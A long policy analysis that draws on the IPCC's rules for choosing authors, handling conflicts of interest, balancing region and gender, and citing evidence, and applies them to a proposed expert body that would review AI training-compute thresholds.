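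Their effort largely worked. Tandon (2025), in *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*, counted 55 AR7 authors at American institutions, second only to Britain's 59. That was about a quarter fewer than the 74 she counted for AR6, and the American share of all authors fell from about 10% to 8%. Pamela McElwee, the Rutgers professor who helped coordinate the nominations, said that the loss of federal support did not account for the whole decline. Inside Climate News reported 46 Americans, perhaps because it classified people with more than one nationality or affiliation differently. It also reported that the American total was as high as in the previous cycle, which Tandon's figures contradict.

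Government scientists almost disappeared from the author list. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration had eight authors in AR6 but only one in AR7, whom the IPCC lists as having retired on 30 April 2025. University scientists could bypass the State Department, but federal employees had little chance of doing the work after the administration told their agencies to stop.

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the IPCC and 65 other bodies. The IPCC replied the next day that participation is voluntary and open to every UN and WMO member, "with or without a formal announcement". The order did not remove any American author, and charities have helped to pay for travel. Calvin had stayed on as co-chair after losing her NASA job, and in August 2025 the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, said he saw no way that she would leave the position. But the American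 government currently has no say in the wording of the summaries.

### The IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy

According to an IPCC (2018) proposal, the task group that drafted the IPCC's 2011 conflict-of-interest policy looked at the rules that international organisations apply to their paid staff, but decided they would suit volunteer scientists badly and might deter them from taking part. The current policy, which the IPCC (2024) last amended in Sofia, defines a conflict as a current interest that could significantly impair a person's objectivity or give any person or organisation an unfair advantage.

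The policy distinguishes a conflict of interest from a bias. Someone has a conflict if they could "secure a direct and material gain" from a report's conclusions. A strong opinion is only a bias, which the IPCC addresses by putting people with other opinions on the same team. A climate scientist who has campaigned against coal for years may therefore be a lead author, while a colleague with a large holding in a solar company might have to sell it first.

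Before authors start work, they list their employer, consultancies, research funding, patents, shares and stock options in the IPCC's *Conflict of Interest Disclosure Form* (2024). They do not have to list diversified funds they do not control. The working group Bureau examines the form, and authors report any changes once a year. An author with a conflict can sell the asset or stay out of the relevant discussions. If neither solves the problem, the Bureau can ask a conflict-of-interest committee for permission to keep an author who makes "a unique contribution". If the committee agrees, it must publish the conflict and its reasons for allowing it.

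The policy has several gaps:

- It does not list contributing authors or expert reviewers among the people it covers.
- It applies only to current interests. An author who has applied for a job at an affected company has a current interest, while one who merely hopes to apply after the report comes out does not.
- Bureaux rely on what people choose to tell them. The guidance for the form appeals to authors' "professionalism, common sense, and honesty".
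- The forms are confidential, and the IPCC destroys them five years after the end of the assessment cycle. Outsiders learn about a conflict only if the committee grants an exception.

The IPCC (2018) reported that in 2013 the committee reviewed the forms of all 45 members of the IPCC's Bureau and its task force bureau and found no conflicts. Some committee members had already worried that people were disclosing too little. If they were right, the review is weak evidence that nobody had a conflict.

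Working for an affected company does not disqualify an author either. Tandon found that the AR7 authors include an employee of the oil company Saudi Aramco and five people from the King Abdullah Petroleum Studies and Research Center in Saudi Arabia. The IPCC reviewed every appointed author for conflicts. There may be good reasons to include people with inside knowledge of the oil industry, but readers cannot judge how the Bureau weighed those reasons because of the confidentiality rule.

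### Compute forecasters with money at stake

These gaps would matter more in a review of compute thresholds, because a chapter on melting ice rarely has an immediate effect on what a particular company may do, while a lower compute threshold could bring a company's next training run under regulation. An employee with stock options in that company would have the direct and material interest that the IPCC's definition describes.

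AI developers' employees are also among the people who know most about algorithmic progress. They can see how much compute their company used, which experiments failed and which improvements it never published. Outside researchers can compare old and new methods on published models, but they may learn about the latest methods a year or two late, if at all.

A modest bias in the experts' estimates would be enough to change who is regulated. If they estimate that efficiency doubles each year, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP should fall to 2.5 × 10^24 after two years. If they estimate that it quadruples, the threshold should fall to about 6 × 10^23. A training run of 10^24 FLOP would be below the first threshold but above the second. A developer just below the threshold gains from a low estimate, while a market leader whose models are far above any likely threshold might welcome a high one, since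 a lower threshold would burden its smaller rivals.

Many of the outside experts also have ties to developers. Epoch AI, a research institute, publishes widely used estimates of training compute and algorithmic progress. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, the institute's test of advanced mathematics for AI models, and Epoch disclosed the funding only in December 2024. In 2025, two researchers who co-wrote its study of algorithmic progress in language models left to help found Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI developers. These ties don't show that the study's estimate was biased. The IPCC's rules would have required the researchers to declare OpenAI's money, but not a company they might start the following year.

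One option is to exclude anyone who works for, owns part of or takes money from a developer. This rule is simple, and critics can check it against public CVs. It is most attractive if the threshold is a ban, because the companies then have the most to lose. But it would remove much of the relevant knowledge, and developers could dismiss the resulting number as the work of people who have never trained a large model. If the rule also covered research grants and free computing time, it might exclude many of the university researchers who could replace the company staff.

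The body could instead admit such people as lead authors and require them to disclose their interests. It would gain their knowledge, and they could question each other's claims in person. The IPCC's unique-contribution clause is a precedent, but the IPCC meant it for exceptional cases. If half the team needed an exception, the clause would no longer protect against conflicts of interest. Divestment and recusal, the usual remedies, would also work poorly. Employees of a privately held company often cannot sell their shares until the company arranges a sale. And an IPCC author can stay out of a discussion of one technology in a long report, whereas a threshold review may cover only one number.

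The third possibility is to let company experts contribute evidence but leave its interpretation to the lead authors. The experts could be contributing authors, who supply data and passages for the lead authors to edit, or witnesses, who answer questions on the record. Under both arrangements, a company can still choose which data to provide, and lead authors with no recent experience of large training runs may not notice what is missing.

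This last arrangement seems the best starting point, provided that the body, unlike the IPCC, makes contributors and witnesses declare their interests publicly. Lead authors should not currently work for a developer, do paid consulting for one or own shares in one. The body could allow research grants and free computing time if it published them, because excluding everyone who receives them would leave too few candidates. It should also recruit some former employees who have sold their shares, since they are most likely to spot a misleading figure, although confidentiality agreements may limit what they can say. A waiting period of perhaps a year before lead authors could join a developer would address conflicts of interest from future jobs, which the IPCC ignores. If hardly anyone qualified under these rules, admitting a few company employees as lead authors, with full public disclosure,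 would be better than a team that could not check the evidence.

### If a state with leading developers refuses to nominate

If the United States or China treated a threshold review body as the United States has treated the IPCC, the body could continue its work under rules like the IPCC's. Universities, scientific societies and safety organisations with observer status could nominate experts from the absent country, and the body could also approach people directly. It would need to register those organisations as observers in advance. The American alliance was able to act within two weeks of the IPCC's call because its members were already observers.

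This route would probably work less well for China, where universities have less freedom to act against the government's wishes. It would also be less useful for AI than for climate science, because climate researchers can do much of their work with published data, while the most important information about AI training is inside companies. If a government told its developers not to cooperate, outside nominations would still produce competent authors, but they would have much less information. The government's own AI specialists would probably be missing from the list too, as the federal climate scientists were.

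The body's rules should state that a review goes ahead without any country that declines to take part. Otherwise a government that dislikes the likely result could block the review by not nominating anyone. The body should also have its own travel budget, because charities may not step in again. Under its current rules, the IPCC tries to pay for authors from developing countries and countries in economic transition when their governments cannot, but its Secretary warned in August 2025 that a shortage of money might limit this support to a few people.

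Experts from an absent country can make the estimate more credible, but they cannot commit their government. The United States left the IPCC even though 55 of the authors were American. A body without the participation of the country with the most important developers might publish a sound estimate that the country does not adopt. It could still keep the country's place open, send it drafts and invite its comments, so that a later government could accept the result without repeating the work.

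### How to tell that selection has gone wrong

People who dislike an assessment often blame the choice of authors. John Christy, a former IPCC lead author who questions mainstream climate science, complained of "the overwhelming bias of those selected as authors" in a statement quoted in Inside Climate News' *What Top Climate Scientists Think of Trump's Treaty Withdrawals*. His complaint alone does not show that the Bureaux chose badly, since a team that reflects the published evidence will contain few people who reject it. A better test for a threshold review would be whether the lead authors include researchers who have published high estimates of the efficiency gain and others who have published low ones. It would be a problem if all of them came from one side while equally qualified nominees from the other were rejected.

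If a national focal point receives two hundred applications and forwards only five, all from one ministry or one company's research partners, the body's selectors can do little to broaden the pool. The body could reveal such filtering by publishing how many people applied in each country and how many the government forwarded. IPCC insiders can also become too comfortable. Emails released in 2009 from the climate research unit at the University of East Anglia strengthened a belief that a few long-standing members were keeping critical research out of the reports. According to Hughes, this drew attention to the balance between veterans and newcomers when the Bureaux chose the AR5 authors.

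Frequent exceptions to the conflict-of-interest rules would mean that the body depends on people those rules are meant to exclude. If nobody declared a conflict, in a field with so much money in it, that would suggest the forms were too vague. It would be equally worrying if the decisive estimate came from a contributing author who had declared nothing, or if several lead authors joined developers soon after a review that favoured those companies.

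A threshold review body could also ask each expert to write down an estimate of the yearly efficiency gain before the first meeting, and later publish the estimates grouped by type of employer and funding. This check would be hard to apply to a long climate assessment. If experts with ties to developers put the gain at twofold and everyone else put it at fourfold, readers would see the split. The experts with ties might be right because they have better data, or they might be protecting their employers, so the lead authors would have to ask them for the data behind their figure before relying on it.

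## Balancing region and gender when expertise is concentrated

Climate researchers work all over the world, and the IPCC drew its 664 AR7 experts from 111 countries. Far fewer people publish estimates of algorithmic progress in AI, and most of them work for American organisations. If a threshold review body copied the IPCC's rules on regional and gender balance, it might not find enough specialists to fill its seats.

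### What the balance rules require

Under the IPCC's procedures, author teams only have to "aim to reflect" the criteria that guide the Bureaux's selection, including region and gender. The only numerical criterion is that a team should have at least one author from a developing country, and normally two or more. Most AR6 chapters had ten to fifteen authors, so a Bureau could meet the minimum with a tenth of the team or less.

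The Bureaux use their judgement for everything else. The rules set no minimum share of women and do not rank the aims, so a Bureau has no guidance when choosing between a second expert on ice sheets and a first author from West Africa. The rules also leave open whether an author is "from" the country of their citizenship or that of their employer.

A Bureau that falls short of the aims may have to reconsider its list, as Working Group I had to do over geographical balance during the selection for AR5, according to Hughes. People who compile such lists complain that many developing countries nominate nobody. In an IPCC survey about the Fourth Assessment Report (AR4), only half of the developing and transition countries that replied had nominated any experts, compared with over 90% of developed countries. Only 38 of the 194 member governments replied, and they were probably the more engaged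 ones.

Governments have set a firmer rule for the Bureau, which leads the IPCC's work, than for author selection. Under the IPCC's election rules (2023), the Bureau's composition "shall reflect balanced geographical representation", and an annex sets out the regional balance.

### The AR7 author teams

The IPCC reports that 51% of the AR7 experts come from developing countries and countries with economies in transition (mostly former communist states). Tandon counted experts by workplace, so a Kenyan scientist at a London university was counted under Britain. She found 42% at institutions in the global south, which she defines as Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, Asia without Japan, and Oceania without Australia and New Zealand. When she counted by citizenship, the split between north and south was even.

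British institutions had the most authors, with 59, followed by American institutions with 55 and Australian ones with 34. But 28 of those at British institutions are citizens of other countries. Scientists from the global south have told Carbon Brief that they often find it easier to apply through an institution in the north. Women make up 46% of the authors in both the IPCC's figures and Tandon's.

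For earlier reports, O'Reilly, Vardy and De Pryck (2024), in *Inside the IPCC*, give a separate set of figures.

| Who is counted | Source | AR5 | AR6 | AR7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors from developing countries and economies in transition | IPCC | Not given | 44% | 51% |
| Authors at institutions in the global south | Tandon | Not given | Not given | 42% |
| Authors from the global south | O'Reilly and colleagues | 31% | 35% | Not given |
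| Women | IPCC | Not given | 33% | 46% |
| Women | O'Reilly and colleagues | 21% | 34% | Not given |

The increase from 35% for AR6 to 51% for AR7 mostly reflects the change of definition. In AR6's Working Group I, 42% of authors came from developing and transition countries by the count Hughes cites, but 33% came from the global south by the count in *Inside the IPCC*.

The smaller AR7 teams also explain part of the rise from 44% to 51%. The IPCC's percentages imply roughly 317 authors from developing and transition countries in AR6 and 339 in AR7. The number from developed countries fell from about 404 to 325, including a drop of nineteen at American institutions. The smaller total explains less of the increase in women's share, since the number of women rose from about 238 to 305.

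The change is clear over a longer period. Working Group I's first report, in 1990, had 35 authors from twelve countries. Only three authors came from developing countries, one each from Brazil, China and India. Women made up 8% of that first assessment's authors.

### Who writes and who is heard

Hughes interviewed IPCC authors and officials, mostly around 2010. O'Reilly and her colleagues attended twelve author meetings during AR6 and conducted more than 200 interviews. Both found that being listed as an author does not give someone an equal say in the text.

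Each chapter usually has two coordinating lead authors, one from a developed country and one from a developing or transition country. All of Hughes's interviews indicated that the one from the developed country takes the lead. That person is more likely to have a research assistant, easy access to journals and fluent English. The lead authors bring in contributing authors, often colleagues they already know. In the first four assessments, 90% of these contributing authors came from industrialised countries, but the headline figures for regional balance exclude them.

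Practical obstacles also limit who can take part. One African author told O'Reilly and colleagues that she had to fly to another city to apply for an Indian visa, and that her colleague was turned back in Frankfurt for lack of a transit visa. When the meetings moved online, she bought mobile data to join by phone, but the connection was so poor that she could barely speak. Authors with children missed the evening conversations in hotel bars where colleagues settled some of the work. Another author thought that, by the end of AR6, most of the key contributors to the SPM, the part that matters most to governments, were European or American.

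Some authors blame the selection instead. In a 2010 survey, one coordinating lead author complained of "politically correct appointments" and called half the lead authors in an AR4 chapter incompetent. A lead author from a developing country agreed, writing that he or she and others had been out of their "intellectual depth". But an African woman in a later survey said she was "never listened to", although she described herself as confident, fluent in English and as qualified as the rest. Her colleagues may well have counted her among the authors who contributed little.

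Some prominent scientists also fail to do their share. A coordinating lead author told O'Reilly and colleagues that some well-known authors were used to having postdocs do their work and wrote very little for the chapter. Another author thought early-career scientists often assess the literature more thoroughly than professors do, because they have more time and are more anxious to do it well.

The IPCC has tried to change how the teams work. After a senior author in Working Group I questioned a younger woman's expertise in her own subject, a co-chair raised the matter in front of nearly 200 authors, and the group's staff hired trainers in inclusive communication. Some authors from the global south said the sessions gave them confidence to speak. But the training was voluntary and took place at the end of long days, so those who most needed it could stay away.

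This evidence is good on how authors experience the work but weaker on how balance affects the conclusions, because interviews cannot show what a team with different members would have written. O'Reilly and colleagues judge that the views of established white men from Europe and America were often over-represented in AR6, even though the teams were more diverse than before.

### How few people estimate algorithmic efficiency

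AI development is much more concentrated than climate research. According to the UN AI panel's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI supercomputers is in the United States, 15% is in China and 10% is everywhere else. American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese institutions produced 35 and the rest of the world produced 13. Companies built 91% of these models. The panel also found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

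Computing power is only a rough guide to where the experts are. Citations give a more direct one. Three works from 2026 cite earlier studies for the yearly gain in training efficiency: Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*; *The Closing Window* (2026); and *From AGI to ASI* (2026). Counting the lead author of each cited study once gives four people:

- Anson Ho of Epoch AI, whose studies all three works cite. He is not the Ho who led the 2023 paper on international institutions.
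- Ege Erdil, who was also at Epoch AI at the time.
- Hans Gundlach of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.
- Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who also led the draft agreement with American and Chinese vetoes.

All three organisations are American. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which had authors and advisers from many countries, also takes its estimate of the gain from a single 2024 study.

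A count of lead authors leaves out their co-authors, some of whom also recur. Tamay Besiroglu worked on both Erdil's 2022 study of image recognition and Ho's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) has five authors, three at Epoch AI and two at Google DeepMind, which funded the work. The count also leaves out company staff who do not publish and researchers whose work is missing from these English-language papers, perhaps including many in China.

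Different teams often depend on the same data. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) used a separate method, based on the length of tasks AI models can complete, to estimate a gain of about 3.5-fold a year, but it took its training compute figures from Epoch AI. A mistake in those figures could affect several estimates that look independent.

Many more people could check an estimate than have published one. Ho, Denain and colleagues combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models and released their code, and a computer can fit their statistical model in seconds. A good statistician in Nairobi or Jakarta could rerun the analysis and challenge its assumptions. People who know how developers train their latest models are much harder to find. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that companies' share of the computing power on which people gain that experience has grown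 rapidly.

### What balance brings and what it costs

Bert Bolin, the IPCC's first chairman, argued that many countries "simply do not trust assessments in which their scientists and policymakers have not participated". His point applies more strongly to a compute threshold, which can restrict what people build. A government in Africa or South America might reasonably distrust a limit drawn up by researchers from the two countries that already have the most powerful models.

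A varied team can also notice problems that a uniform one misses. In the Second Assessment, economists in Working Group III calculated the social cost of climate change by valuing a life at $1.5 million in the rich countries of the OECD and at $150,000 in developing countries. Developing countries objected, and approval of the report stalled. A team with more authors from those countries might have caught the problem during drafting, although one scholar Hughes cites thinks better handling of the review comments would have been enough.

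The UN AI panel found that current models produce unsafe output more readily in languages with little digital text than in English. Its example was an AI-powered scam in East Africa that might involve mobile money. A review team that tested only in English could set the compute threshold too high to catch a model that is dangerous in Swahili. It might also underestimate how much a lower threshold would cost a university with no compliance staff.

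The case against quotas begins with the small pool of experts. A climate chapter can tolerate a few weak authors because it draws on a large literature and hundreds of reviewers check it, but an efficiency estimate rests on a handful of studies that disagree widely. *The Closing Window* puts efficiency gains at threefold to sixtyfold a year, so after one year a threshold of 10^25 FLOP should fall to somewhere between 3.3 × 10^24 and 1.7 × 10^23. Panel members who cannot judge between those figures will have to follow somebody who can, and a large, varied panel could lend its authority to a number that three or four people chose.

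Quotas can also give too much power to the few people who qualify. If a region has only two specialists and the rules reserve two seats for it, the body would struggle to replace either of them or to enforce its conflict-of-interest rules against them, and their government or employer would gain leverage over the work.

Experts in a small pool can still disagree, which weakens the case for regional and gender balance as a cure for groupthink. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach's team challenged Ho's earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold gain over a decade. They found that the gain depends heavily on the size of the training run and could be as little as twentyfold for very small ones. Both teams worked in the United States. Differences in method may matter more than nationality for checking the calculations.

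### Filling forty seats

The UN AI panel has 40 members from 37 countries, and about half are women. The United States and China have two members each, together a tenth of the seats, although they have nine-tenths of the computing power by the panel's own figures. Some members work outside the country they are listed under. Adji Bousso Dieng, listed under Senegal, has taught at Princeton, and Hoda Heidari, listed under Iran, has taught at Carnegie Mellon.

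Suppose a threshold review body also had 40 seats, and 60 people in the world could produce an efficiency estimate from scratch. If these experts were distributed like the computing power, 45 would be in the United States, 9 in China and 6 elsewhere, including perhaps 3 in the global south. The figure of 60 is a guess, and expertise may not follow hardware that closely, but the example shows how different rules would work.

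| Rule for filling the seats | United States | China | Other countries | Specialists, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the specialists | 30 | 6 | 4 | 40 |
| 17 seats for the global south, the AR7 share | 20 | 9 | 11 | 35 |
| National shares as on the UN AI panel | 2 | 2 | 36 | 10 |

The proportional panel would have the most expertise and very little chance of acceptance, since more than 190 countries would share four seats.

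A quota based on the AR7 share would reserve seventeen of the panel's forty seats for the global south, but Chinese specialists could take nine of them because Tandon's definition includes China. The panel would then meet its target while the United States and China held 29 seats. A cap on the number of members from each country would prevent this, but it would also bring the panel closer to the UN's distribution, which has far fewer specialists.

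With national shares like the UN AI panel's, at most ten of the forty members could make an estimate themselves. Ten are enough to do the calculation, but the other thirty would have to decide whether to believe them. If the ban on developer employees also ruled out half of the specialists outside the United States and China, that maximum would fall to seven.

Gender balance raises a similar problem. If one specialist in six were a woman, the pool would have ten women to fill the twenty women's seats on an evenly divided panel. The body could fill the remaining seats with women who are economists, lawyers or security experts, many of whom would be useful. But if most of the women on the panel were outside the group doing the estimates, the panel would repeat the IPCC's problem of equal numbers but unequal influence.

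### Pairs, training posts and a two-tier body

Pairing authors from richer and poorer countries is the cheapest remedy, but the IPCC's experience suggests that it does little if one partner has the staff, the contacts and the better English. A threshold review body could instead have the partners lead separate teams in different regions. Each team would estimate the gain from the same data without seeing the other's answer, then the two would meet to explain any difference. The second team would add salary and data-access costs, but it would make the estimate more credible even if regional balance were not a goal.

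Training posts would enlarge the pool of experts. The IPCC has chapter scientists, usually early-career researchers, who help authors with references and drafts. One told O'Reilly and colleagues that checking references was unrewarding, while another wrote a large part of a chapter and never became a lead author. A threshold review body should pay its trainees, give them part of the estimate to work on and name them as authors if they write that part. The UN AI panel suggests regional residencies and joint doctoral programmes to develop talent, and these could supply candidates. But training takes years, so the first reviews would have to rely on people who already have the skills.

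The third remedy is to have a group of about twelve specialists calculate the gain, with the balanced forty-member panel overseeing them. The advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report is a partial precedent. The report's interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), lists the panel's members by country.

The only regional quota the specialist group would need is a rule that no country may supply more than half its members. In the example above, six Americans, three Chinese and three people from elsewhere would satisfy that rule, and all twelve could be specialists. Within that limit, the body should mix specialists who have made high estimates with specialists who have made low ones.

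The panel would do its most important work before the calculation, when it would choose which abilities to track, which languages to test and which costs to smaller developers to estimate. Members from countries without large AI companies can contribute as much to these choices as members from California. After the calculation, the panel could question the result, ask for a new calculation under different assumptions and publish its objections, but it could not change the figure.

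This arrangement seems better than a single balanced team, and it still allows for the paired estimates and the training posts. It could fail if the specialists wrote the questions as well as the answers, or if the panel approved whatever they sent. To prevent this, the panel should have two or three of its own analysts who can rerun the calculation and who do not report to the specialist group. It should also record who proposed each change to the questions and whether the specialists accepted it, so that outsiders can see whether members from smaller countries had any influence.

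## Choosing what evidence the experts may use

To estimate how fast algorithms improve, experts need to know how well models perform and how much compute their developers used to train them. Anyone with access to a model can test its performance. The compute figure usually has to come from the developer, and the largest developers don't disclose it. IPCC authors rarely have this problem, because climate scientists publish most of their data.

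### What IPCC authors may cite

Under Annex 2 of the IPCC procedures, authors give priority to peer-reviewed literature, meaning work that other specialists checked before publication. They may also use conference proceedings and reports from governments, companies and research institutes, but must take extra care to check the quality of these sources. Newspapers and magazines are generally not valid sources of scientific information. Blogs, social media, broadcasts and scientific results shared through personal communication are not acceptable.

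The IPCC relies on sources other than peer-reviewed journals more than its reputation suggests. Peer-reviewed journal articles made up 84% of Working Group I's references in the Third Assessment Report, but only 59% of Working Group II's and 36% of Working Group III's. Much of the evidence on adaptation and energy comes from ministries, development banks and industry. Van den Hurk (2025), a co-chair of Working Group II, noted in slides about the special report on cities that practitioners' experience often appears only in such sources.

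Authors may cite unpublished material if they can fully justify it. They send a copy to the technical support unit, and the working group's co-chairs must give it to any reviewer who asks during the review. The IPCC's Secretariat keeps a copy afterwards in case somebody alleges an error. The same rules apply to papers that a journal has not yet published.

The IPCC does keep its drafts confidential for a time. Expert reviewers must agree not to cite, quote or distribute them, according to an IPCC (2024) factsheet on the review process. But anyone with relevant expertise can register as a reviewer, and parts of two AR6 drafts reached the press in 2021. An AI developer would want much better protection for its trade secrets.

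Each working group also sets cut-off dates, so that authors have time to evaluate the newest papers. For AR6, a paper needed a journal's acceptance about one to three months before the authors finished the final draft, according to the IPCC (2024) factsheet on literature. The deadline for submitting papers to journals is much earlier. The IPCC's *Cut-Off Dates for literature to be considered for AR5* (2012) gave it as 31 July 2012 for Working Group I, fourteen months before governments approved the group's summary.

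The gap is only slightly shorter for the cities report. Papers must be submitted by April 2026 and accepted by October 2026, according to Van den Hurk's slides. The IPCC's *Outline of the Special Report on Climate Change and Cities* (2024) schedules government approval of the report for mid-March 2027, about eleven months after the newest papers were submitted. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a compute threshold should fall by a factor of about 2.7 over that time.

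The IPCC's protocol for correcting errors covers only mistakes that authors could have avoided with the information they had, so a finding that appears after the cut-off has to wait for another report.

### The false date for the Himalayan glaciers

In the Fourth Assessment Report, published in 2007, authors did not check the source for a claim about Himalayan glaciers. Working Group II's chapter on Asia gave a very high likelihood of the glaciers disappearing by 2035 if warming continued at the current rate. As The Hindu noted, the source, a 2005 report by the conservation group WWF, had not been peer reviewed.

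WWF had taken the date from a 1999 *New Scientist* article, which reported a glaciologist's remark. In the next sentence of its paragraph, the IPCC said that the glaciers' area would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2035. A 2010 letter to *Science* by the glaciologist Graham Cogley and three colleagues traced these figures to a 1996 study that gave the year as 2350 and referred to all glaciers outside the polar regions. Himalayan glaciers cover less than a tenth of the 500,000 square kilometres.

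Several reviewers came close to catching the mistake, though the six experts who reviewed the section in the first draft did not criticise it. On the second draft, one reviewer pointed out that the glaciers could not both disappear and still cover 100,000 square kilometres. The authors recorded that they had missed this, but left the text as it was. Another reviewer cited research on growing glaciers in the western Himalayas, and the authors replied that they could not get hold of the papers. The Indian government asked them to support the claim in the draft Summary for Policymakers or delete it. They deleted it from the summary but left it in the chapter.

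The error stood for almost three years. In January 2010 the IPCC's leaders admitted that the authors had not properly applied the required standards of evidence to the paragraph, which was part of a 938-page volume. They maintained that the broader conclusion about shrinking glaciers and water supplies was sound (IPCC, 2010). It was, but critics of climate science had already made the date famous.

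In March 2010 the IPCC's chairman and the UN Secretary-General asked the InterAcademy Council to review the organisation's procedures. The reviewers found the rules on literature adequate but said that authors did not always follow them. At the time, authors were supposed to mark sources that had not been peer-reviewed in the reference list, but the reviewers found few such marks in the 2007 report. They asked the IPCC to give clearer guidance on judging these sources, list unacceptable ones and properly enforce the marking rule.

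That October the Panel agreed to act on the advice immediately, according to an IPCC (2010) press release, and in May 2011 it decided to apply its literature rules more strictly (IPCC, 2011). The present annex names unacceptable sources, but it does not require the marks and puts every source into the same reference list, so a reader still has to work out which ones were peer reviewed. In November 2011 the Panel also raised the maximum number of review editors per chapter to four because their workload had grown (IPCC, 2011).

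The new rules would not automatically have prevented the error. Authors may still cite a campaign group's report, and the ban on citing magazines helps only if they check the group's own sources. Cogley and his colleagues could expose the mistake because every document in the chain was public. If the date had come from a confidential submission, outsiders could have shown that it was implausible but could not have traced its source.

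### Why the rules fit AI badly

AI researchers publish their best-reviewed work in conference proceedings, which the IPCC treats as a secondary source. They usually post it online months earlier as a preprint, before any peer review. The main estimates of training compute come from Epoch AI, which publishes many of them in a database or a newsletter. The IPCC's rules would let authors use the database after checking it, but the newsletter would probably count as a blog, which the rules exclude. The rules also exclude personal communications, so if company staff corrected a mistaken estimate in conversation, authors could not use the correction.

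Peer review is also slow compared with the pace of the field. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, but did not explain the training in detail. The Chinese developer DeepSeek described a way of achieving similar results in a preprint in January 2025, and *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version that September. Experts limited to journal articles would have learned of the method a year after OpenAI demonstrated the results, and OpenAI must have been using it for some time before that.

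The UN AI panel's *Preliminary Report* describes the same difficulty for AI policy in general, where governments that wait for firm evidence may get it too late to act. A threshold review body could therefore drop the preference for journals and admit any source whose data and method its own analysts had reproduced. It could admit other sources only with a published note on what the analysts could not check.

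This test would work well for a paper with public code, but it can't be applied to numbers that nobody has published. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, its technical report gave neither the model's size nor its training compute, and cited competition and safety as reasons. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, agrees with a leaked account of the training that the newsletter SemiAnalysis published that year, but OpenAI has confirmed neither. An author who cites the estimate may be relying indirectly on a leak, much as the IPCC's authors relied on a magazine through WWF. The estimate may well be right, but someone should check where its inputs came from before using GPT-4 as a baseline.

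### Which models have public compute figures

An outsider can estimate a model's training compute if the developer publishes the number of active parameters (N) and the number of tokens in the training text (D). Tokens are words or parts of words, and active parameters are those the model uses to process each token. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters, so total compute is roughly C = 6 × N × D.

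| Model | Released | What the developer published | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | April 2025 | 17 billion active parameters, 40 trillion tokens | 4.1 × 10^24 by the formula |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | April 2025 | 22 billion, 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 by the formula |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | July 2025 | 32 billion, 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 by the formula |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | February 2026 | 40 billion, 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 by the formula |
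| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | No total | About 5 × 10^26, estimated by Epoch AI |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | No total | Less than GPT-4.5, in Epoch AI's judgement |

The first four are open models, which anyone can download, and all of them are below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The models that a threshold is mainly meant to cover have no published totals. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave none for their flagship models of 2025 and do not appear to have given any for those of 2026. Companies can choose to disclose these totals, as Meta did in 2024 when it published a figure of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for its largest Llama 3.1 model.

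The formula also leaves out a growing part of the compute used to develop a model. It covers the main training run but not the later training by trial and error that developers now use heavily to improve reasoning, or the compute another model used to write training text. Two models with the same total in the table may therefore have needed quite different amounts of compute.

To estimate a closed model's training compute, researchers have to start from the hardware. Suppose a company used 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second, for 100 days. At 35% of top speed, the chips would have performed 3 × 10^26 operations. At 25% the total would be 2.2 × 10^26, and at 50% it would be 4.3 × 10^26. Researchers may also have the number of days wrong, or not know how many of the chips were used for other work.

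### What the EU can demand and what it must keep secret

A regulator can already obtain much of the missing information. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. An annex to the Act lists the required contents, including training compute in FLOP, training time, training methods, and the main design choices with the reasons for them. Providers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. A provider can be fined for giving misleading information in response to a formal request.

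These files would be close to ideal for measuring algorithmic progress, but they have gaps. The duty applies only to models on the EU market, so the files may miss better methods in models that a developer uses only internally. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025, including the older models that would serve as the baseline. Developers of open models are exempt from the documentation duty unless the model counts as one with systemic risk.

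American rules would add little to this evidence. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on new models, but those documents do not have to include training compute. The federal requirement to report large training runs ended in January 2025.

The AI Office cannot freely pass its files to a threshold review body, because Article 78 of the Act requires officials and others involved in applying it to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information. The Commission may share such information with regulators outside the EU if they have a confidentiality agreement, but the article does not mention international scientific bodies. The Commission could probably publish statistics that do not identify any company, though this is difficult when only a few companies train models of the relevant size.

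The EU's scientific panel has a better way to get evidence. It can ask the Commission to request information from a provider when the panel needs it for its work, and its members have a duty of confidentiality. A threshold review body would need a similar power in its founding agreement, because its access to developers' records would otherwise depend on the developers' goodwill.

### Four ways to handle secret data

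#### Published literature only

If the body used only public sources, outsiders could read each one, rerun the calculation and dispute the assumptions. This option is the closest of the four to IPCC practice and could start immediately.

A developer could still mislead the body by publishing true but incomplete figures. In December 2024, DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model cost about $5.6 million. It stated in its paper that this excluded earlier research and experiments, but many commentators took the figure for the whole cost of developing the model. A less careful developer could omit that qualification. Other teams would then fail to match the result with the stated compute, but they might need a year to be sure that they couldn't. If a developer published nothing about an important new method, there would be no sign of it until somebody else discovered it.

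The result would probably be credible to academics but out of date for regulators. It would also reward the developers who disclose least, because they face no penalty for withholding information.
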